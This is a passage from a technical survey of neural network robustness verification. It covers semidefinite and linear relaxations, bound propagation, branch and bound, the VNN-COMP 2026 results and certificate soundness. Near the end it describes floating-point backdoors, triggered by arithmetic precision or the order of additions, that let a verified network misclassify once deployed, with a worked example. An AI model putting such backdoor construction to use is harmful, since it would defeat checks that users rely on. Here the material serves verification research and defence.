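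Let s² be the matrix's value for z². The constraint y² = yz implies that (y - z/2)² has the value s²/4, and positive semidefiniteness then limits y - z/2 to at most s/2. So the relaxation allows outputs up to

y ≤ (z + s)/2.

The true output is (z + |z|)/2, so the relaxation is loose when s is larger than |z|.

Neurons that read the same inputs cannot all have a large s. In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, so z1² + z2² = 2x1² + 2x2², which the input constraints limit to 4e². If s1 takes its largest value, 2e, then s2 must be 0. The triangle program has no such limit and in effect uses 2e for both. The largest possible sum s1 + s2 is 2√2e, which gives

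r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + √2e.

The triangles give a limit of x1 + 2e, while the true limit is x1 + e. With r3 ≥ x1, the bound on the margin is 1 - 1.914e, attained at x1 = e, and the certified radius is 0.522. This is better than the triangle program's 0.4 and slightly better than the 0.5 from the convex hulls of the separate ReLUs, but worse than the 0.667 from the joint constraint on r1 and r2.

### Why neither relaxation is always tighter

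For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the SDP. If z lies in [-1, 3], the matrix entry representing z² can be as large as 2z + 3, so the SDP allows outputs up to (z + √(2z + 3))/2. At z = 0 this upper bound is about 0.87, while the triangle's is 0.75. The two upper bounds agree across the interval only when it is symmetric about zero.

This difference can determine whether a network is certified. For example, if the margin is 0.8 + 0.75x - ReLU(x), with x between -1 and 3, the true minimum is 0.05, and the triangle relaxation gives exactly this value. The SDP relaxation's minimum is -0.075, at x = 0.5, so it fails to certify the network.

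The triangle's upper line is linear in the entries of P, so a verifier can add it to the SDP and get a bound at least as tight as either relaxation gives alone. The same is true of the linear constraints from the previous section. In the example network, adding the hulls of r1 and r2 bounds r1 + r2 by 2e as well as by x1 + √2e, which raises the certified radius to at least 0.586.

The SDP's advantage over the linear program can grow with the number of neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues consider m ReLUs reading d inputs between -1 and 1, with weights chosen at random from -1 and 1, and bound the sum of the outputs from above. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows every neuron to output d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least md/2. With very high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. For m = d, the ratio of the linear program's bound to the SDP's therefore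 grows at least as fast as √d. The true maximum also grows like m√d + d√m, so the SDP is loose only by a constant factor on these networks.

### Certificates on MNIST and their cost

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks at epsilon = 0.1 on 1,000 images. Two have one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained to keep a bound on its gradient small, and the other was trained with Wong and Kolter's method. The third network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained adversarially. The table shows the percentage of images that each method left uncertified and the percentage on which the PGD attack succeeded.

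| Training | PGD | SDP | Triangle program | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 15 | 20 | 97 | 35 |
| Wong and Kolter | 18 | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Adversarial | 9 | 18 | 100 | not applicable |

The SDP gave useful certificates for all three networks and beat the triangle program even on the network trained for that program's bound. The 100% in the last row probably exaggerates the difference, because both methods took their hidden intervals from interval arithmetic, whereas LP-ALL would have used tighter ones. The intervals in the other two rows are exact, so those comparisons are fair. On the first network, the SDP also did better than the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which is exact but could not finish every case and left 30% uncertified.

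The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program, and standard solvers could not handle convolutional networks. The SDP's matrix has a row for every neuron, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size, and the work per step of a standard solver grows with the cube.

The Burer–Monteiro method reduces the number of unknowns by writing P as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. This makes the problem non-convex again, so the solver may stop at a local minimum, whose value is not a valid bound without further proof. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) reports that SDP verifiers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with such solvers and faster hardware.

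### When the relaxation is exact, and why depth spoils it

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied the related problem of finding the input nearest to the original, in Euclidean distance, whose output lies within a tolerance t of a given target. With a suitable target, any solution is an adversarial example, so an exact answer gives an upper limit on the robust radius but does not certify the decision.

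For a single ReLU, Zhang determines exactly when the SDP relaxation is tight. If the original input is -1 and the output must be within t of a target of 1, the relaxation is tight when t is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. At t = 0.6, the nearest solution is x = 0.4, at distance 1.4 from the original input, while the SDP gives 1.386.

For a whole hidden layer, he proves that two conditions together are enough. If ẑ is the target, ẑ_min its smallest entry and x̂ the original input, they are

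- t < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ))
- every entry of Wx̂ - ẑ is smaller in size than ẑ_min² / (2tκ)

where κ measures how close the weight matrix W comes to losing a direction. The first condition requires every neuron to be on at the target. The theorem also needs WWᵀ to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs.

Adding a layer can loosen the SDP relaxation even when the layer doesn't change the function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), and for both, the closest input to -1 whose output is within 0.4 of 1 is at distance 1.6. The SDP gives exactly 1.6 for one layer but only 1.43 for two.

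Zhang explains this by treating each relaxed value as a vector. The solution is genuine only if all these vectors lie along one axis. With one layer, the output vector must lie in a ball centred on that axis, so the ball's nearest point to the origin is also on the axis. With a second layer, the region allowed for the first layer's output is a hyperboloid instead of a ball. Points off the axis can then be almost as close to the origin, and the relaxed solution moves to one of them.

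His experiments on MNIST are consistent with this. On a convolutional network, a solver with two columns in Y found an exact solution in every case when the problem used only the first layer, and in no case when it used two or more layers. Each case took 15 to 60 minutes.

### Why a Euclidean ball is hard for interval-based methods

Enclosing a Euclidean ball in a box can enlarge its radius by a factor of √n, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Bound propagation minimizes its final linear function over the ball itself, so it loses tightness earlier, when it bounds the ReLUs with lines that must hold over a whole box of pre-activations.

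Suppose the inputs of the example network range over the disc x1² + x2² ≤ e². The smallest true margin is again 1 - 1.5e, at (e, 0). Both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 range over [-√2e, √2e], and the upper lines add up to x1 + √2e. With the best slope for r3, the lower bound on the margin is 1 - 1.914e.

In the SDP, the disc limits s1² + s2² to 2e², so s1 + s2 is at most 2e and r1 + r2 is at most x1 + e. The bound is therefore exact. This argument relies on only one fact about the squares of the pre-activations, which a verifier can use without solving a semidefinite program.

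### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN uses this fact inside bound propagation. It takes the coefficients g of a linear bound from alpha-CROWN, which tunes the lower slopes by gradient ascent, and computes a better constant term. Suppose z lies in a ball of radius R around zero, and we want a lower bound on c·ReLU(z) of the form g·z + h. Four steps give the constant h.

1. For each neuron, c_i ReLU(z_i) - g_i z_i equals (c_i - g_i)|z_i| when z_i is positive and g_i|z_i| when it is negative. It is therefore at least φ_i|z_i|, where φ_i is the smallest of c_i - g_i, g_i and 0.
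2. For any λ > 0, φ_i|z_i| is at least -λz_i²/2 - φ_i²/(2λ).
3. Adding these up over the layer and using the limit R² on the sum of the squares gives h = -(λR² + ‖φ‖²/λ)/2.
4. The best choice, λ = ‖φ‖/R, gives h = -R‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the Euclidean length of φ.

The parameter λ is the dual variable of the ball constraint in the SDP, and each layer needs only one. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune it by gradient ascent along with the slopes. If the ball is not centred at zero, the formula has extra terms that depend on the centre.

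For a zero-centred ball, alpha-CROWN's constant is -R times the sum of the |φ_i|, which can be up to √n times as large in magnitude as -R‖φ‖. Chiu and colleagues prove that -R‖φ‖ is the best possible constant for the given g. By their theorem, √n is the maximum gain, although it is described as the minimum in one passage of their paper. The factor applies only to the constant, not to the complete lower bound. For minus the sum of 100 ReLUs, the constant improves from -50R to -5R, and the complete lower bound improves from -55R to -10R, which is exact.

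This guarantee holds only in this special case. To get R for a layer, SDP-CROWN multiplies the input radius by the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the example network, this norm is √3 for the three pre-activations together. The margin bound becomes 1 - 1.725e, which gives a certified radius of 0.580, compared with 0.522 for alpha-CROWN and 0.667 for the full SDP.

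### Keeping the image of the ball

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, wide in some directions and narrow in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be far too wide in the directions where the tilted one is narrow. Chiu and colleagues, who include three of SDP-CROWN's four authors, address this looseness in the 2026 preprint *Affine-Image Propagation*.

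Their method reduces geometric loss by keeping the tilted ellipsoid, which is the image of the previous layer's set under the weights. This image is exact for the first layer. The method also reduces functional loss by tuning the coefficients g freely instead of taking them from alpha-CROWN.

The exact image requires a separate λ_i for each neuron and a limit on the largest eigenvalue of WᵀΛW, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λ_i. Enforcing this limit exactly would require a dense semidefinite constraint, so the method uses an upper bound on the eigenvalue that is easier to compute. The bound adds each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries, with adjustable scaling factors. It suits convolutional layers because two inputs interact only if some filter position covers both, so most entries of the matrix are zero.

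In the example network, the relevant matrix is already diagonal. With λ = 1/(2e) for r1 and r2 and a negligible λ for r3, the constant is exactly -e, so the bound is 1 - 1.5e, as tight as the full SDP bound.

### Verified accuracy under Euclidean perturbations

The next table gives the percentage of images that each verifier proved both correctly classified and robust, with average seconds per image in brackets. The radii are Euclidean. BICCOS adds cutting planes to beta-CROWN's branch and bound, and the last column adds branch and bound to the affine-image method. Both had a limit of 150 seconds. Training kept the spectral norms small in the first four networks but not in the last five.

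| Network | Radius | PGD limit | Alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 50.5 | 1.5 (1) | 40.5 (58) | 32.5 (2) | 44 (2) | 49.5 (8) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 0 (8) | 0 (150) | 79.5 (33) | 82.5 (5) | 82.5 (7) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 (3) | 3 (143) | 49.5 (9) | 52.5 (7) | 58 (11) |
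| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 (11) | 6 (140) | 63.5 (39) | 66.5 (8) | 70.5 (14) |
| MNIST, CNN-small, normal | 0.15 | 98 | 3 (2) | 30.5 (112) | 42 (8) | 69 (10) | 86.5 (27) |
| MNIST, CNN-small, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 (2) | 3.5 (147) | 33 (8) | 90.5 (4) | 96.5 (7) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, normal | 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 (2) | 25 (104) | 34.5 (7) | 51.5 (21) | 61.5 (40) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 (3) | 13.5 (123) | 9 (8) | 39.5 (25) | 49 (49) |
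| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 (3) | 13.5 (116) | 14.5 (7) | 37.5 (21) | 42 (43) |

SDP-CROWN extends certificates of this kind to much larger networks than a full SDP can handle, such as the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, which has about 65,000 neurons. But the special training is partly responsible for the results. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms certifies 47.5% of images on ConvLarge in about a second, far more than alpha-CROWN or BICCOS. The training also reduces accuracy, and the fully connected MNIST network classifies only 79% of unperturbed images correctly.

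The 2025 paper ran a full SDP on only one network, a fully connected MNIST network. The full SDP certified 53% of images in about 0.3 hours each, close to the 54% upper bound from the attack in that test. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds, and LP-ALL certified 9%. These results do not support the paper's description of SDP-CROWN's tightness as approaching that of full SDP methods.

On the five networks without special training, the affine-image method raised the certified share by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier, or by 27 to 63.5 with branching. The best earlier verifier was SDP-CROWN on four of the networks and BICCOS on CNN-A-Adv. Multiplying spectral norms certified nothing on any of the five. Even with branching, the certified share was 2 to 14.5 points below the upper bound set by the attack.

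Only some of these gains come from the image of the ball. On the specially trained networks, the method used the same propagated ball as SDP-CROWN, so its improvement of 2 to 11.5 points there probably comes mainly from tuning g. On the other five networks, it applied the image constraint only to the first layer.

### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues does not include the constraint that the product of two ReLU outputs is never negative. Adding such conditions gives a doubly non-negative relaxation, in which the matrix is positive semidefinite and every entry is at least zero. It represents each neuron by two non-negative numbers, y and y - z, whose product is zero. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) uses this splitting to obtain an exact formulation, which requires the matrix to equal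 BBᵀ for some B without negative entries. Even testing this condition is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation lies between the SDP and the exact problem in tightness.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, solve it with a Y of only two columns. To show that a solution is a global minimum, a verifier needs a set of multipliers that pass a further semidefinite test. The added sign conditions allow many sets of multipliers, and the one the solver returns may fail the test even at the global minimum, so their procedure searches for one that passes. On 100 small ReLU networks, the bound matched the exact mixed-integer result in 95% of cases. This result comes from a preprint and does not show how tight the relaxation would be on networks of the size in the table above.

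### Exactness from sparse connections

Sum-of-squares relaxations extend the SDP to products of more than two values. They prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. The order of the relaxation limits the degree of these terms, and order 2 allows up to degree 4. Higher orders give tighter bounds, but the optimization problems quickly become too large to solve.

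*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves that the order-2 block-sparse SOS relaxation is exact for some networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. The theorem requires that each unstable neuron share inputs with at most one other. Two neurons that share inputs must depend on them through the same single combination, and each must have enough private inputs to turn it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. The objective must also satisfy a condition.

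This preprint is purely theoretical, and ordinary networks rarely meet its conditions because every neuron in a fully connected layer usually takes every pixel as input. The example network doesn't meet them either, because r1, r2 and r3 all take x1 as input.

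## Choosing a method within a time limit and checking its certificate

A verifier can split the perturbation ball into smaller pieces and compute a looser bound on each, rather than seek the best single bound over the whole ball as the methods so far do. Even a loose bound may be positive on a small piece. In the tests of Weng and colleagues, Fast-Lin was about 130 times as fast as linear programs, so in the time of one linear-program certificate it could bound all 128 cases that seven on/off splits produce. The linear programs certified a radius only about 10% larger, and well-chosen splits can gain much more than that.

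### Branch and bound on ReLU signs

Branch and bound keeps a list of cases, which at first contains only the whole ball. It repeats three steps until the list is empty or time runs out.

1. It bounds the margin over one case. If the bound is positive, the case contains no counterexample and leaves the list.
2. Otherwise it may run an attack inside the case. A misclassified input ends the search, because the network is not robust.
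3. If the case is still undecided, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU with input z, splits the case into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, and puts both halves on the list.

A split makes the chosen ReLU linear in each half. It may also shrink the intervals of other neurons, because each half contains fewer inputs.

Suppose we split the example network on r3, which means splitting on the sign of x1. If x1 ≥ 0, r3 equals x1, and the inputs to r1 and r2 lie in [-e, 2e] instead of [-2e, 2e]. Their upper lines become (2/3)(z + e), so r1 + r2 is at most (4/3)(x1 + e) and

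m ≥ 1 - (4/3)e - (5/6)x1.

The minimum is 1 - (13/6)e, at x1 = e. If x1 ≤ 0, the same steps give 1 - (4/3)e. The worse half determines the result, so the certified radius rises from 0.4 to 6/13, or about 0.46. If the verifier keeps the old intervals, the bound stays at 1 - 2.5e, so the whole gain comes from recomputing them.

| ReLUs split | Worst bound over the cases | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
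| none | 1 - 2.5e | 0.400 |
| r3, old intervals | 1 - 2.5e | 0.400 |
| r3, new intervals | 1 - (13/6)e | 0.462 |
| r1 | 1 - 2.5e | 0.400 |
| r3 and r1 | 1 - (13/6)e | 0.462 |
| r1 and r2 | 1 - 1.5e (exact) | 0.667 |

Splitting on r1 alone does not improve the bound, because the case with r1 on still contains the corner (e, e). The true value of r2 at that corner is 0, but its upper line allows e. Splitting on r2 as well removes this error.

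The split with the largest immediate gain may therefore be a poor first choice. Let e = 0.6, and suppose the verifier always chooses the ReLU that most improves the worse half. It starts with r3, then has to split r1 and r2 too, and ends with four proved cases. If it starts with r1 instead, the half with r1 off already has a bound of 0.1. Splitting the other half on r2 gives two cases, each also with a bound of 0.1, so three cases are enough. In a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, every extra level of splitting can double the number of cases.

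### Beta-CROWN's multipliers

The backward pass ends by minimizing a linear function over the whole ball, so on its own it ignores the sign condition that defines a case. In the case where r3 is off, keeping the old intervals gives m ≥ 1 - 2e - x1. The minimum of this bound over the full square is 1 - 3e, which is worse than the bound without a split.

Beta-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In this half x1 ≤ 0, so βx1 is never positive and we can add it to the lower bound:

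m ≥ 1 - 2e - (1 - β)x1.

At β = 1 the bound is 1 - 2e, the true minimum of the linear function over the half. For a ReLU fixed on, the verifier subtracts βz instead. If the split neuron is in a deeper layer, the verifier includes the extra term in the coefficients at that layer, and the backward pass carries it to the input. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers by gradient ascent together with the lower slopes and stop at any time.

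In this example the verifier could also shrink the square to x1 ≤ 0, because the split is on an input coordinate. But the condition for r1 to be on, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, cuts the square diagonally, so no smaller box can express it.

Without the multipliers, branch and bound might never finish. When r1 and r2 are on and r3 is off, the margin is 1 - 2x1 and no ReLU remains to split. At e = 0.6, the margin's minimum over the square is -0.2, although only the centre satisfies all three sign conditions. Setting β = 2 for r3 cancels x1 and gives the correct minimum, 1.

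### Cutting planes and clipping

GCP-CROWN extends the same idea from sign conditions to any linear constraint, giving each constraint its own multiplier. The constraints may involve the on/off switches a of the mixed-integer encoding. BICCOS derives such constraints, called cuts, from cases that branch and bound has already proved.

For example, let e = 0.45 and suppose the verifier has proved the case with r1 and r2 both on, where the bound is 1 - 1.5e = 0.325. A counterexample can't have both switches at 1, so the verifier can add the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The encoding already requires r1 ≤ 2e·a1 and r2 ≤ 2e·a2, so r1 + r2 is now at most 2e. This gives a single lower bound of 1 - 2e = 0.1 on the margin of every input outside the proved case. Without the cut, the bound over the square is -0.125.

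Clip-and-Verify uses the condition that a counterexample must have a margin m of zero or less, as Ehlers did with linear programs. It applies this condition to linear bounds that the backward pass has already computed, and discards inputs that cannot be counterexamples. At e = 0.5, the first pass over the example network gives m ≥ -x1/2, so a counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0. A second pass over that half gives m ≥ 1/3 - (5/6)x1, which leaves only x1 ≥ 0.4. The inputs to r1 and r2 now lie in [-0.1, 1], and a third pass gives a lower bound of 0.159 on m. Since this bound is positive, the verifier has ruled out all counterexamples without splitting any ReLU.

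On this network, repeated clipping works at every radius below 2/3, though at 0.6 it takes seven passes. It is unlikely to work as well on an image classifier, where the bound depends on hundreds of inputs and a single inequality excludes little of each input's range. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' own figure, a reduction of over 50% in problem size and running time on networks with Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system settles into its intended state.

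### VNN-COMP in 2026

The verification competition VNN-COMP tests how well these combinations work in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools in July 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, each with its own time limit.

A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect answer, and received nothing for a timeout. The organizers scaled the scores so the best tool on each benchmark received 100. They awarded no points for speed, so the ranking reflects which queries a tool can decide within the time limit, but not how quickly it decides them.

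| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

Alpha,beta-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 NeuralSAT decided 89% of the queries on the safeNLP benchmark but scored zero on it because of 86 penalized answers. Two developers built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines tuned slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a GPU.

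SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and never splits. The next table compares its proofs with alpha,beta-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Open | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
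| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 (residual networks) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (residual network) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
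| Traffic signs (binarized networks) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, splitting and its accompanying techniques raised the number of proofs from 54 to 139. Reluplex could need hours for a single query on these networks, but three tools now decide each of the 186 queries within 116 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the benefit on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, because the benchmark organizers removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU.

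Alpha,beta-CROWN left 208 regular queries undecided, 190 of them from five benchmarks: the vision transformers, CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training. The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The tool decided every query on VGGNet-16, where some queries change just one pixel, but left 77 undecided on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights or activations take only the values 1 and -1.

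The Relusplitter benchmark contains both original networks and versions rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same. Alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 queries. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true properties.

### Choosing a method

The evidence supports trying methods in the following order.

1. Run an attack first. SuperSimple's PGD attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as alpha,beta-CROWN found, and no relaxation can help once a counterexample exists.

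2. Choose the family of relaxations by the norm. Bound propagation suits l-infinity and l1 balls. For Euclidean balls, the affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues is a better choice, since it certified far more images than alpha-CROWN on every network they tested. Full semidefinite programs suit only small networks with a generous time limit.

3. Decide what to split by counting inputs and unstable ReLUs. PyRAT splits the input region on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ReLU networks. Splitting the inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has only five, but not images. On smaller networks, alpha,beta-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver with intervals from alpha-CROWN.

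4. Take the training method into account. For a network trained with IBP, start with IBP or CROWN-IBP, because training has tightened exactly those bounds. After ordinary or adversarial training, expect to need branching or joint constraints, because even LP-ALL can leave many robust images uncertified.

5. Increase the effort gradually. Compute one bound with tuned slopes, then branch. If the number of open cases keeps growing, a tighter starting bound may pay for itself. The joint constraints that Shmuel and Katz added before branching not only settled more queries but also cut the running time by 17%.

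6. Try a second tool on whatever remains. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, where NNV stands for neural network verification, found that the best verifiers complement each other more than any one of them dominates. For instance, nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, but each solved many queries that the other did not.

This list omits LP-ALL because it is very slow and its bounds cannot be tighter than the single-neuron barrier allows. It is more useful for measuring how loose a faster method is.

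Certified training doesn't guarantee quick verification. In Challenging Certified Training, alpha,beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 test queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Run one at a time, those timeouts alone would take almost 35 days. The networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an IBP loss. The timeout rate was 1.3% on networks trained for epsilon = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but between 6.6% and 14.3% on those trained for 2/255. Training for the larger radius probably restricts the network more, which makes it easier to bound, but six networks are little evidence.

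### Checking that a proof is a proof

A certificate from branch and bound can contain the list of cases, the intervals, the slopes and the multipliers. Checking these values takes much less time than searching for good ones. A separate program needs to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that every interval is valid, then run one backward pass per case with the recorded values. For the example network at e = 0.6, it would check three cases, each with a bound of 0.1.

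VNN-COMP does not yet require such evidence when a tool claims that a property holds, so the judges can reject the claim only if some tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

Correct answers do not show that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, optimizes from the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if every output it has computed is within the allowed range. Its developer states that this method is unsound, but SobolBox still received credit for 204 "proofs" and the full score on two benchmarks, because sampling often gives the right answer.

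There is similar doubt about the vision transformer results. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while alpha,beta-CROWN, in second place, had 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten penalized answers on two other benchmarks and proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100. Its 77 additional transformer proofs need an independent check before they are treated as progress.

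Penalty counts also need careful interpretation, because they combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples. Agate had the most penalties, 955, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexample files. SoundnessBench tests for false proofs more directly, because it contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. That benchmark produced alpha,beta-CROWN's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's.

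### The verified network and the deployed network

Robustness proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the values the deployed program computes. They found that every verifier they tested lacked practical soundness, including those that handle their own rounding errors correctly.

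The result of a floating-point sum can depend on precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2^24 + 1. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 can give 0, but reordering it as 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order on each run, so a practically sound verifier has to bound every output that an input can produce.

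An attacker can exploit this difference. Suppose we add a hidden sum t = 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 to the example network and change the margin to m + 10(t - 1). In exact arithmetic, and in a verifier that uses double precision, t is 1, so the margin is still m and the robust radius is still 2/3. But if the deployed program adds from left to right in single precision, t is 0 and the margin falls by 10, so the program misclassifies every input in the square. Szász and colleagues built backdoors of this kind, whose trigger is the precision or order of operations rather than a particular input.

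Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the verified program would still differ from the deployed one. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with careful rounding bounds the exact value of a sum. To bound the deployed value as well, the verifier needs an order of additions that produces the extreme result. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as one way to achieve soundness in practice.

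Even without an attacker, a tiny positive bound is weak evidence of robustness. In single precision, each addition with a result around 10 can be off by almost 0.0000005, and a network performs thousands of additions, so a margin bound of 0.000001 could come from rounding alone. It is safer to require a margin well above the expected error, fix the order and precision of operations where possible, and run the attack on the deployed program.

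Rounding also affected the rules of the 2026 competition. In earlier years, judges accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. The new rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't invalidate another tool's proof.

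On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 queries, alpha,beta-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, for a total of 51. At least one query therefore counted as both proved and refuted, probably because of the tolerance rule.

### Checking a claim of tightness

A comparison of two relaxations is fair only if both use the same hidden intervals. On the network extended with r4 and r5, better intervals alone tripled the triangle program's bound. If a paper lets each relaxation compute its own intervals, its results mix the effect of the relaxation with the effect of the intervals. A two-line bound that beats "the linear program" is a warning sign of this, because triangles over the same intervals can never be looser. Ideally, a paper should report results with the same intervals, which measure the relaxation, and results with each method's own intervals,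 which measure the whole verifier.

The inputs must also be the same. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100, but we can infer little from this about how many ordinary test images alpha-CROWN can certify there, because the selection removed the easiest ones. A percentage far below earlier results for the same method and network often indicates such a selection. In a very small sample, a few images can also change the result substantially.

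Timeouts can reverse a ranking. Two of the MTL-IBP networks were trained on CIFAR-10 for epsilon = 2/255.

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network has higher certified accuracy, but the wider network may be more robust, because the verifier left more images undecided for the wider network. Reporting only certified accuracy hides this possibility.

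Timeouts also distort average running times. Leaving them out favours a tool that finishes only easy queries, so a short average time is suspect if the tool solved few queries. Counting each timeout as a run of the full time limit understates the slower tool's time, as it did for the linear-program verifier in the tests of Xu and colleagues. Reporting how many queries each tool solves within several time limits avoids both problems, provided the hardware is comparable.

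A weak attack makes every relaxation look looser than it is, because the attack sets the upper bound on how many images any verifier could certify. For the first 1,000 images on the MNIST network ConvBig, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives a bound of 831, while Müller and colleagues, using a stronger attack, give 804. OptC2V certified 771, so its apparent shortfall is 60 images with the first bound and 33 with the second.

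A certified radius that is too large is easier to detect than one that is too small. If the radius is larger than the distance to a known adversarial example for the same image, either the certificate is false or the two results use different networks, norms or pixel scales.
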